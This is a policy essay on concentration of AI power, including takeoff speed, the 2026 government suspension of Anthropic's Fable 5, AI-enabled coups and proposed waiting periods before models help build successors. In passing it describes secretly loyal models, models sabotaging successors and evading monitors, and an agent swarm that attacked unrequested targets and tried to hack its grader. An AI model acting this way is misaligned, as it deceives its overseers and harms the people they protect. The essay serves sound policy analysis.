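The leader is almost certain to win if the lag is about 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3. Its chance of winning falls to about 0.3% if the lag is about 15 days and an attack takes 30, with a defence still taking 3.

The lag always helps the leader, so a defence comes too late even if it takes only as long as the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defence may often be slower than attack, at least in hacking. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If each side looks just hard enough to find a single flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. The defender is more likely to win only once it has searched so thoroughly that few flaws remain.

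The model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long and that only an AI that has finished its takeoff can defend anything. The second assumption is probably false in a slow transition, because governments and other companies could spend years using strong AI to repair their software, watch the leader and prepare to shut down its data centres. Their defences would be much weaker if the leader went from ordinary AI to superintelligence in two months. Speed therefore matters mostly because it affects how strong everyone else is when the leader finishes its takeoff.

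A fast takeoff makes a single winner more likely, but only if the leader has a substantial head start and others can't stop it with weaker AI. Speed alone doesn't determine whether the winner would be a company, a government or an AI, or whether it would use its advantage. Power could also become concentrated in a slow takeoff. A large country could pull ahead over ten years, and a company could gradually gain influence over a government without being far ahead in technology.

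### Three kinds of concentration

Power over AI could become concentrated without anyone being close to world domination. People who call AI concentrated may mean that few organisations develop the best models, that few organisations run them for others, or that few people decide what the models do.

| | Who develops it | Who runs it | Who decides what it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sold by subscription | One company | The company or a cloud provider | Millions of users, within the company's rules |
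| Open-weight model | One company | Anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs it |
| AI researchers used only internally | One company | The same company | Its leaders and some of its staff |

Few organisations can now afford to develop a leading model, and a small number of companies run most of the data centres. Yet hundreds of millions of people choose what to ask their chatbots every day. The claims that AI is highly concentrated and that it is widely dispersed can therefore both be right.

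Cloud computing suggests that the users' share of control is at least partly real, even though whoever holds the weights and the chips can cut everybody else off. Amazon owns the servers it rents out, but its customers decide what runs on them. Amazon could not take the servers back for its own use without ruining the business, and contracts also bind it, much as they bind a bank that holds other people's money.

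Users' control therefore depends on the provider needing their money or fearing the courts. In a fast takeoff, a developer that already had enough chips might no longer need customers, and the takeoff could be over before a court heard any case. Users could also lose control to the model itself. If millions of copies of one model shared a hidden goal, having millions of different people instruct them would make little difference.

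### Refusing, changing and withdrawing a model

Customers can lose access to a model. Within a month of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had refused some requests, changed the model's safeguards and, because of a government order, withdrawn the model entirely.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not immediately and reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

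The letter gave no details of the government's security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding, and said the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

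Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export control law unprecedented because the order targeted the mere use of a model. It also reported doubts about whether the government can legally decide who uses AI. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government had not published the order, so the public could not judge it.

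According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic on 26 June to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept Fable 5 blocked. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how Anthropic had met the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

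When the dispute ended and customers regained access, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials can test them and their safeguards before a broad release. It offered staff and computing power for this testing.

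On 26 June, OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, rather than under an order, and that it had told the government who the partners were. It objected to such arrangements as a long-term default because they kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer networks.

About 20 partners had access before OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July with the government's approval, Quartz (2026) reported. By then, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had evaluated them, and OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. An executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review. The Decoder noted that there were still no binding standards for releasing such models, so neither company could have known in advance what it had to do.

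Both interruptions lasted less than three weeks, though even that would be a long time in an intelligence explosion. Both were possible only because the companies ran the models on servers they controlled. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, an order to the company could not have taken the model away from people who had already downloaded it.

Companies can also refuse governments. Relations between Anthropic and the US government broke down earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026). Yet the two continued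 to work together. Security analyst Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026) mentions reports that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive hacking operations.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a private developer can limit what a government does with AI. But the public had no more say in the refusal than in the government's order, and another company might have agreed.

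### How a small group could seize a government

A group that wanted power could start by taking control of its own government, without first dominating the world. In *AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how advanced AI could make this easier for a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company.

Coups have always depended on many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and the plotters have to trust one another. That trust is hard to maintain because, as Bostrom describes, if 60 people out of 100 can seize power and shut out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Everyone involved therefore has some reason to keep to the existing rules. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and plotters would remove much of this protection against coups.

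A president could take control by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey the president personally, even when an order is illegal. Someone could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helped build later ones, it could pass on its loyalty, and an army might eventually adopt the later models without knowing whom they served.

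Exclusive access to the best systems is the route to control most closely tied to public access. A few people could set thousands of copies of a superior model to work on hacking, propaganda and political strategy. Their opponents would have only weaker AI to help them detect the plot and respond.

Every developer has exclusive access to a model between first using it and releasing it, so executives don't have to plan a coup to get that access. This matters little at present, since the leading models are only weeks or months apart and no known model could run a coup. It would matter much more if a few months' lead meant a large difference in ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought, which also published the study of coups, argues that an intelligence explosion would demand decisions far faster than human institutions are designed to make them. Courts and legislatures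 would be trying to stop a group whose AI advisers worked around the clock and improved every week.

Limiting access inside the company may not help if the danger comes from the chief executive. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give employees access to internal systems according to need, and that a special board oversee how the company uses them. These rules would make it harder for a rogue employee to misuse a model, but strict access limits would also leave fewer witnesses if the chief executive misused one. The board would help only if the chief executive couldn't overrule it or keep it from seeing what the systems were doing.

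Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the case for taking it seriously rests on what AI might be able to do. The argument is most plausible for countries whose armies and civil services already rely heavily on AI. Where a coup still depends on human soldiers, a plotter would have to persuade them to obey, even with excellent advice from AI.

### One national project or several

Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to takeoff. The United States had not done this by the summer of 2026, but Quartz reported in July that OpenAI and the Trump administration were still discussing a possible government stake in the company. Some plans for governing AI go further and would merge the leading Western developers into a single project.

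Davidson and Hadshar compare such a project with several competing ones. They think it very unclear which would be better, but lean against merging because it would concentrate power.

The main argument for merging is that companies would have less reason to neglect safety if they no longer competed. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit may be modest, because teams inside the project could still race, and regulation could restrain separate companies instead. Competition also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in one another's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

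A project that pooled all Western chips might move faster and build a larger lead over China, which would give it time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause when the danger was greatest.

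Security is similarly uncertain. A single project would have fewer separate systems to protect and more government help protecting them. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew very large, its additional staff and buildings would give attackers more ways in. Davidson and Hadshar see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they are not security experts.

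They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would probably get worse AI, and get it later. It would also work more closely with the government, which would make a coup easier. A well-designed project could reduce these dangers, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But with no rivals of its own, the project would have to keep supplying good models only as long as its own rules required it, and whoever ran it might be able to change those rules.

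A national project would at least answer to voters in theory. Bostrom points out that scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb, but the army controlled them, the government controlled the army, and the government answered to the American electorate. That electorate was about a tenth of the world's adults, and hardly any of them knew the project existed. A secret AI project would have the same weakness, and its leaders might be able to avoid answering to voters afterwards.

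Davidson and Hadshar say their view would change if only a single project could keep its weights safe, or if China did not speed up in response. Their view also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the probability of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thinks it is much higher, and who believes a merged project would be more careful, could reasonably accept more concentration of power to reduce that risk.

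The events of June 2026 slightly weaken the case for having several projects, because competition between companies protects the public from any one company better than from a government with power over all of them. From 26 to 30 June, the public could not use the newest models from either OpenAI or Anthropic because of the US government. The companies' older models stayed on sale, as did models from China, where the US government had no comparable power over developers. A merged Western project would have left the public with fewer alternatives.

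## Proposals to put public release first, or to delay it

So far, companies and officials have decided on public access to the best models case by case, often at a few hours' notice. Legislators could instead set rules in advance, requiring developers either to release a model before using it for AI research or to withhold it if it is dangerous. People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about which rule would help, because some worry about strangers misusing a model and others about what it might do inside the company that built it.

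### The case for early public use

OpenAI calls its policy of releasing each stronger model in turn "iterative deployment". In his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one and that regular releases help make it gradual. He wrote that releases let people try the systems, adjust the economy and pass laws while the stakes are still fairly low. They also let the company learn from real use what it could not have worked out in theory, so it has more than "one shot to get it right".

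Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if release began to help malicious actors too much, disrupt society or speed up an unsafe race. The essay doesn't explain how the company would judge whether this had happened. The policy also suited OpenAI's business, because the company was about to start selling GPT-4.

Users find faults that developers miss. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything. The company's tests had looked good, although a few testers felt something was slightly off. Users posted examples within days, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. Millions of people will quickly notice a fault like this because it shows up in ordinary conversation.

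Society adapts much more slowly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added rules for such models to its draft AI law in June 2023. The law's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out. Early release starts this process sooner but doesn't speed up legislatures, so it helps far more in a ten-year transition than in a six-month one.

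Public access also shares power, though unequally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a developer's internal 36-hour research run, which uses about 31 million tokens, with a $200-a-month subscription, which allows about 3 million in the same time. On those figures, a subscriber could do about a tenth as much with the same model. A developer can also start thousands of such runs at once.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. The new company planned to sell nothing before it built superintelligence, to protect itself from commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually and in advance. He argued that people find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet, so developers have to show people the systems. He still saw merit in the original plan, and said that even a company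 following it would release its superintelligence in stages.

Sutskever also predicted that developers would become much more cautious once AI started to feel powerful. That happened at Anthropic in 2026, but public use had little to do with it. In September, Amodei said he wanted to slow down because AI had sped up AI research inside the companies, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Developers can see all this without releasing anything, so Sutskever's argument for showing people AI is strongest for the public, who can't.

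### What openness does to a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that sharing AI research is mostly good in the short run, because more people benefit from it. But he saw a serious drawback in the period just before superintelligence. If the leading projects share their code and methods, they will be closer together, and each will have less time to spare for safety.

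If making a system safe takes four months of extra work, a leader who is six months ahead can do that work and still finish first. If openness has cut the lead to one month, the leader has to choose between safety and winning. Bostrom granted that openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep AI's benefits to itself. He favoured partial openness, in which outsiders can contribute to a project's safety work and examine its plans and goals.

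A company that sells access to a model shares much less than one that publishes its code, but a release can still intensify a race between developers. Google had built chatbots similar to ChatGPT without releasing them, and it announced a competitor less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Rivals can also distil a model once it is on sale, by training their own models on its outputs. Anyone who wants to require early release therefore has to explain why it wouldn't leave the leading developers with even less time for safety.

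### Release before research

On 2 December 2026, Patel proposed that no developer be allowed to use a model to help build its successor until the model had been publicly deployed for at least 90 days. He expects companies to keep their best models to themselves by default, so he wants to make release a condition of using them to build successors, which is what he thinks companies most want to do with them. He thinks the rule would help researchers improve alignment through experience, alert the public and governments, stop power from concentrating in the leading company and weaken the AI race.

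Developers would not have to release every model, or release any model as soon as they finished training it. They could take time to make it honest and to build safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Patel would also let the public version refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to build their next model while American companies were still waiting. This partly answers Bostrom's worry. The rule would cover the whole industry, so no American company could get ahead by skipping the wait either.

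Patel gives the example that Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable had also been in public use. Fable 5 was released on 9 June, so ninety days of public use would have ended on 7 September, more than six months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. If the 19 days for which Anthropic suspended Fable didn't count, the wait would have lasted until 26 September.

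Anthropic would presumably have released Fable sooner under such a rule, which is the rule's purpose. But that incentive is also dangerous, because every extra week spent on safeguards before release would delay the company's research by a week, penalising the care that Patel wants developers to take. A regulator would need the power to block a release that came too early. Officials could then stop a company's research as well as its sales by refusing a release, which would give them far more control than the US government had over Anthropic in June.

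Legislators would also have to define release. If a distilled model counted, OpenBrain in *AI 2027* could release Agent-3-mini, wait three months and go back to using the full Agent-3 in private. The law would probably have to require the public model to have the same weights as the internal one, with only the safeguards differing, and require the company to provide enough computing power for ordinary customers to use it at a reasonable price.

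### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think that their companies' best models are already too dangerous to release, and under the rule such a model could never help with AI research. Patel welcomes this. He compares a company that keeps a model from the public but lets it build the next one to someone who won't take a pit bull to the park and leaves it at home with the baby. His argument has four steps:

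1. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release doesn't trust its training and monitoring to prevent serious harm.
2. A developer that uses the model for AI research relies on that training and monitoring to keep it from sabotaging its successor.
3. Sabotage would be worse than misuse, because the successor will be able to do everything the present model can do and more.
4. A developer that won't take the smaller risk should not take the larger one.

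The first step fails when the developer is worried about the users rather than the model. An honest engineer could safely use a model that always does exactly what it is told to speed up training code, but a terrorist could use the same model to design a pathogen. If one in a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users wanted to cause mass harm, that would be about 1,200 people. At the same rate, the chance of finding even one such person among 5,000 employees would be about 0.5%, before any background checks.

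Conversely, a model might refuse every request about pathogens and still insert hidden flaws into its successor's training data. A classifier that recognises questions about viruses would not detect those flaws.

Patel replies that the problems of public release are among those a developer has to solve anyway. If its monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, they can't be trusted to catch a swarm of agents corrupting the next model. This is plausible where both jobs depend on the same method, such as reading a model's written reasoning. But the jobs differ enough that a developer could be good at either one and bad at the other. A monitor on a public model has to check millions of conversations cheaply, each within seconds, while users can keep rewording a request until it succeeds. A monitor inside the company can be slow and expensive and can raise many false alarms,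 but it has to judge code that few people fully understand, written by a model that may know how the monitoring works.

AdamYedidia gives a more modest version of the argument, that a developer should take the lower-stakes risk first. This requires only that release be less dangerous than automated research, not that the safeguards be the same. Release is likely to be less dangerous if the worst that customers could do is steal data or break into websites. This is much less clear if they could start a pandemic, because a company can quickly halt its research but can't recall a virus. On the other hand, people would notice a pandemic, while a well-hidden flaw could pass unnoticed from one model to the next for years.

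Ninety days of trouble-free public use would also be weak evidence that a model was safe to use for research, and AdamYedidia doubts this part of the proposal as well. Public use would reveal a lot about jailbreaks and flattery but very little about sabotage, because customers who ask for recipes and spreadsheets give a model few chances to influence its successor, and a model hiding its aims would have good reason to wait for a better chance. If the public version refuses to do AI research, customers won't test the relevant behaviour at all.

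The rule could still be worth having even if the 90 days proved nothing about alignment, because the public would learn what AI can do.

### Waiting without releasing

The rule amends a proposal that Amodei (2026) had published two days earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants a law that would bar developers, for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the period substantially. He aims to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process.

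Anthropic is trying out a much shorter version on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Neither the trial nor the proposed law requires public release, so a developer could wait out the period and then use the model privately for as long as it liked.

The table shows how the three rules would have applied to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not said when it finished training the model, so the first two waits are assumed to start on 24 February, when wide internal use began.

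| | Length of the wait | Must the public have the model? | When Anthropic could have used Mythos Preview to improve future models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days from the end of training | No | 10 March 2026 |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | No | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's rule | 90 days from public release | Yes | 7 September |

A waiting period slows research only a little at today's pace, because the company can keep using its previous model. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a 60-day-old model can handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the newest one can, and a 90-day-old model can handle tasks a little over half as long. The restriction becomes more severe as progress speeds up. If time horizons doubled every month, a 90-day wait would leave researchers with a model that could handle tasks only an eighth as long. The idea is attractive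 because it would slow a developer much more in an intelligence explosion than at today's pace.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two". Scaling up from the 60-day result, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months, and probably longer, because the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day wait did.

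The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar, but they come from essentially the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. A law covering only "significantly" better models would cause less delay, because a company could improve its models in small steps.

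The statistician Olle Häggström thinks the trial is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI that Anthropic can no longer stop is six generations of Claude away. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the waits would total 84 days. He had earlier compared Anthropic's plans to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He wants Anthropic to stop the car, whatever its competitors do.

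The same calculation gives 12 to 18 months for the longer waiting period, about what Amodei asked for. But Häggström generously assumed that no progress happens during the waits. The takeoff model doesn't make that assumption, which is the main reason its delays are much shorter than 12 months.

Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. He doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligence, and America's lead over China is too short for it to slow down alone for many years.

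Competition explains why Anthropic hasn't adopted the longer period alone. Google was only about seven weeks behind in October, so a company that delayed by two months could lose first place. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) also points to pressure from investors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen the 14-day period over time.

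Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. According to Lifland, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The delay may have done more for security, because Anthropic moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

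The political scientist Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), objects to companies setting the pace at all. He was responding to the September essay, before the waiting periods existed. He accepts that the essay's concern is sincere, but notes that it wasn't strong enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market launch. He expects the company to revise any voluntary limit that gets in its way, and says the regulation Anthropic favours tends to match what it already does, which puts its rivals at a disadvantage.

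The November proposals answer part of Karpf's objection, because a government agency would set and enforce the longer wait. The objection applies in full to the 14-day trial, which Anthropic designed and could end whenever it chose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but still calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

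### The case for holding a model back

People who would delay release are mostly worried about hacking and biological weapons. Once a model is public, its developer has to block every attempt at misuse, since a dangerous user needs to get past the safeguards only once. A delay gives defenders time to prepare, and those who defend software can make good use of it, as the partners in Project Glasswing did.

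Delaying a model's release gives defenders limited time, because open-weight models were only about six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity in October. Defenders get the full benefit of a three-month delay, but if a company keeps a model back for two years, attackers will probably have an open-weight equivalent long before then. It would perhaps arrive later than usual, because nobody could distil the original. Once attackers have it, further delay mostly keeps the model from honest users.

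Defences against biological weapons take longer to build than software fixes. A programmer can fix a flaw in a day, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured. Delaying a model's release by a few months would therefore achieve little. The risk of biological misuse is a reason to block the model's ability to help with it for years, but not necessarily to withhold everything else the model can do. Anthropic blocked only certain abilities in Fable 5, though this works only as long as users can't get around the blocks.

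A delay in release can also widen the gap that worries Patel. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If the company still used new models internally after each 14-day wait, its staff would keep getting better AI while its customers did not.

### Dangers that start before release

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities shortly before releasing it. In January 2025, METR argued that this is too late. Pre-release testing suits cars, toys and medicines because those products mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can endanger everyone before its release if someone steals its weights, employees misuse it, or the model itself carries out sabotage.

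METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone uses them. It also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from its customers or stop using it internally, but the weights will still exist, and someone can steal them.

METR still wants pre-release tests, which can prevent many kinds of misuse by customers. But it thinks developers should also forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid training one that their safeguards can't handle. At a minimum, they should test for dangerous abilities before staff start using a model widely. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use was a small step in this direction.

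The argument exposes gaps in each of the proposals, because none of them deals with all the dangers.

| Danger | Delaying release | Waiting before AI research | Release before AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Reduces it for a time | No effect | Increases it if the safeguards fail |
| Theft of the weights | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Misuse by the company's leaders | May increase it, because outsiders have weaker AI | Little effect | Reduces it, because outsiders have similar AI |
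| A model sabotaging its successor | No effect | Gives time for tests | Gives more time for tests |

The time is useful only if someone competent runs the tests and can act on the results. Under all three proposals, the company's own staff could still be the only people who know what the tests found.

### Outsiders inside the company

Vetted access doesn't show outsiders how a company trains its models or what its agents do. Amodei therefore proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products.

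Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but its chief executive concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Evaluators working in Anthropic's offices could look for what the company had left out. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September and agreed on terms with METR in October.

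The proposal is modeled on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the law puts them there and the government can impose heavy fines. A company that invites evaluators in can revoke their access if they annoy it. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to join the company, and that if they earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in its success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

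METR's first results do not fit either description well. METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which a captured evaluator might have played down. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. The law that Amodei proposed in November would make embedded evaluators compulsory at every frontier company, so a company could not simply dismiss them. It would not by itself settle who pays them or what they may publish.

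The US government has chosen a weaker approach. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

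The accord partly addresses METR's complaint about late testing because its controls cover training, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the biggest risks from the audit, and still claim to have met its commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave this gap. A company could satisfy it with either an outside auditor who checks agreed controls once a year or a team with employee-like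 access. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and Mascellino mentions no duty to publish their findings.
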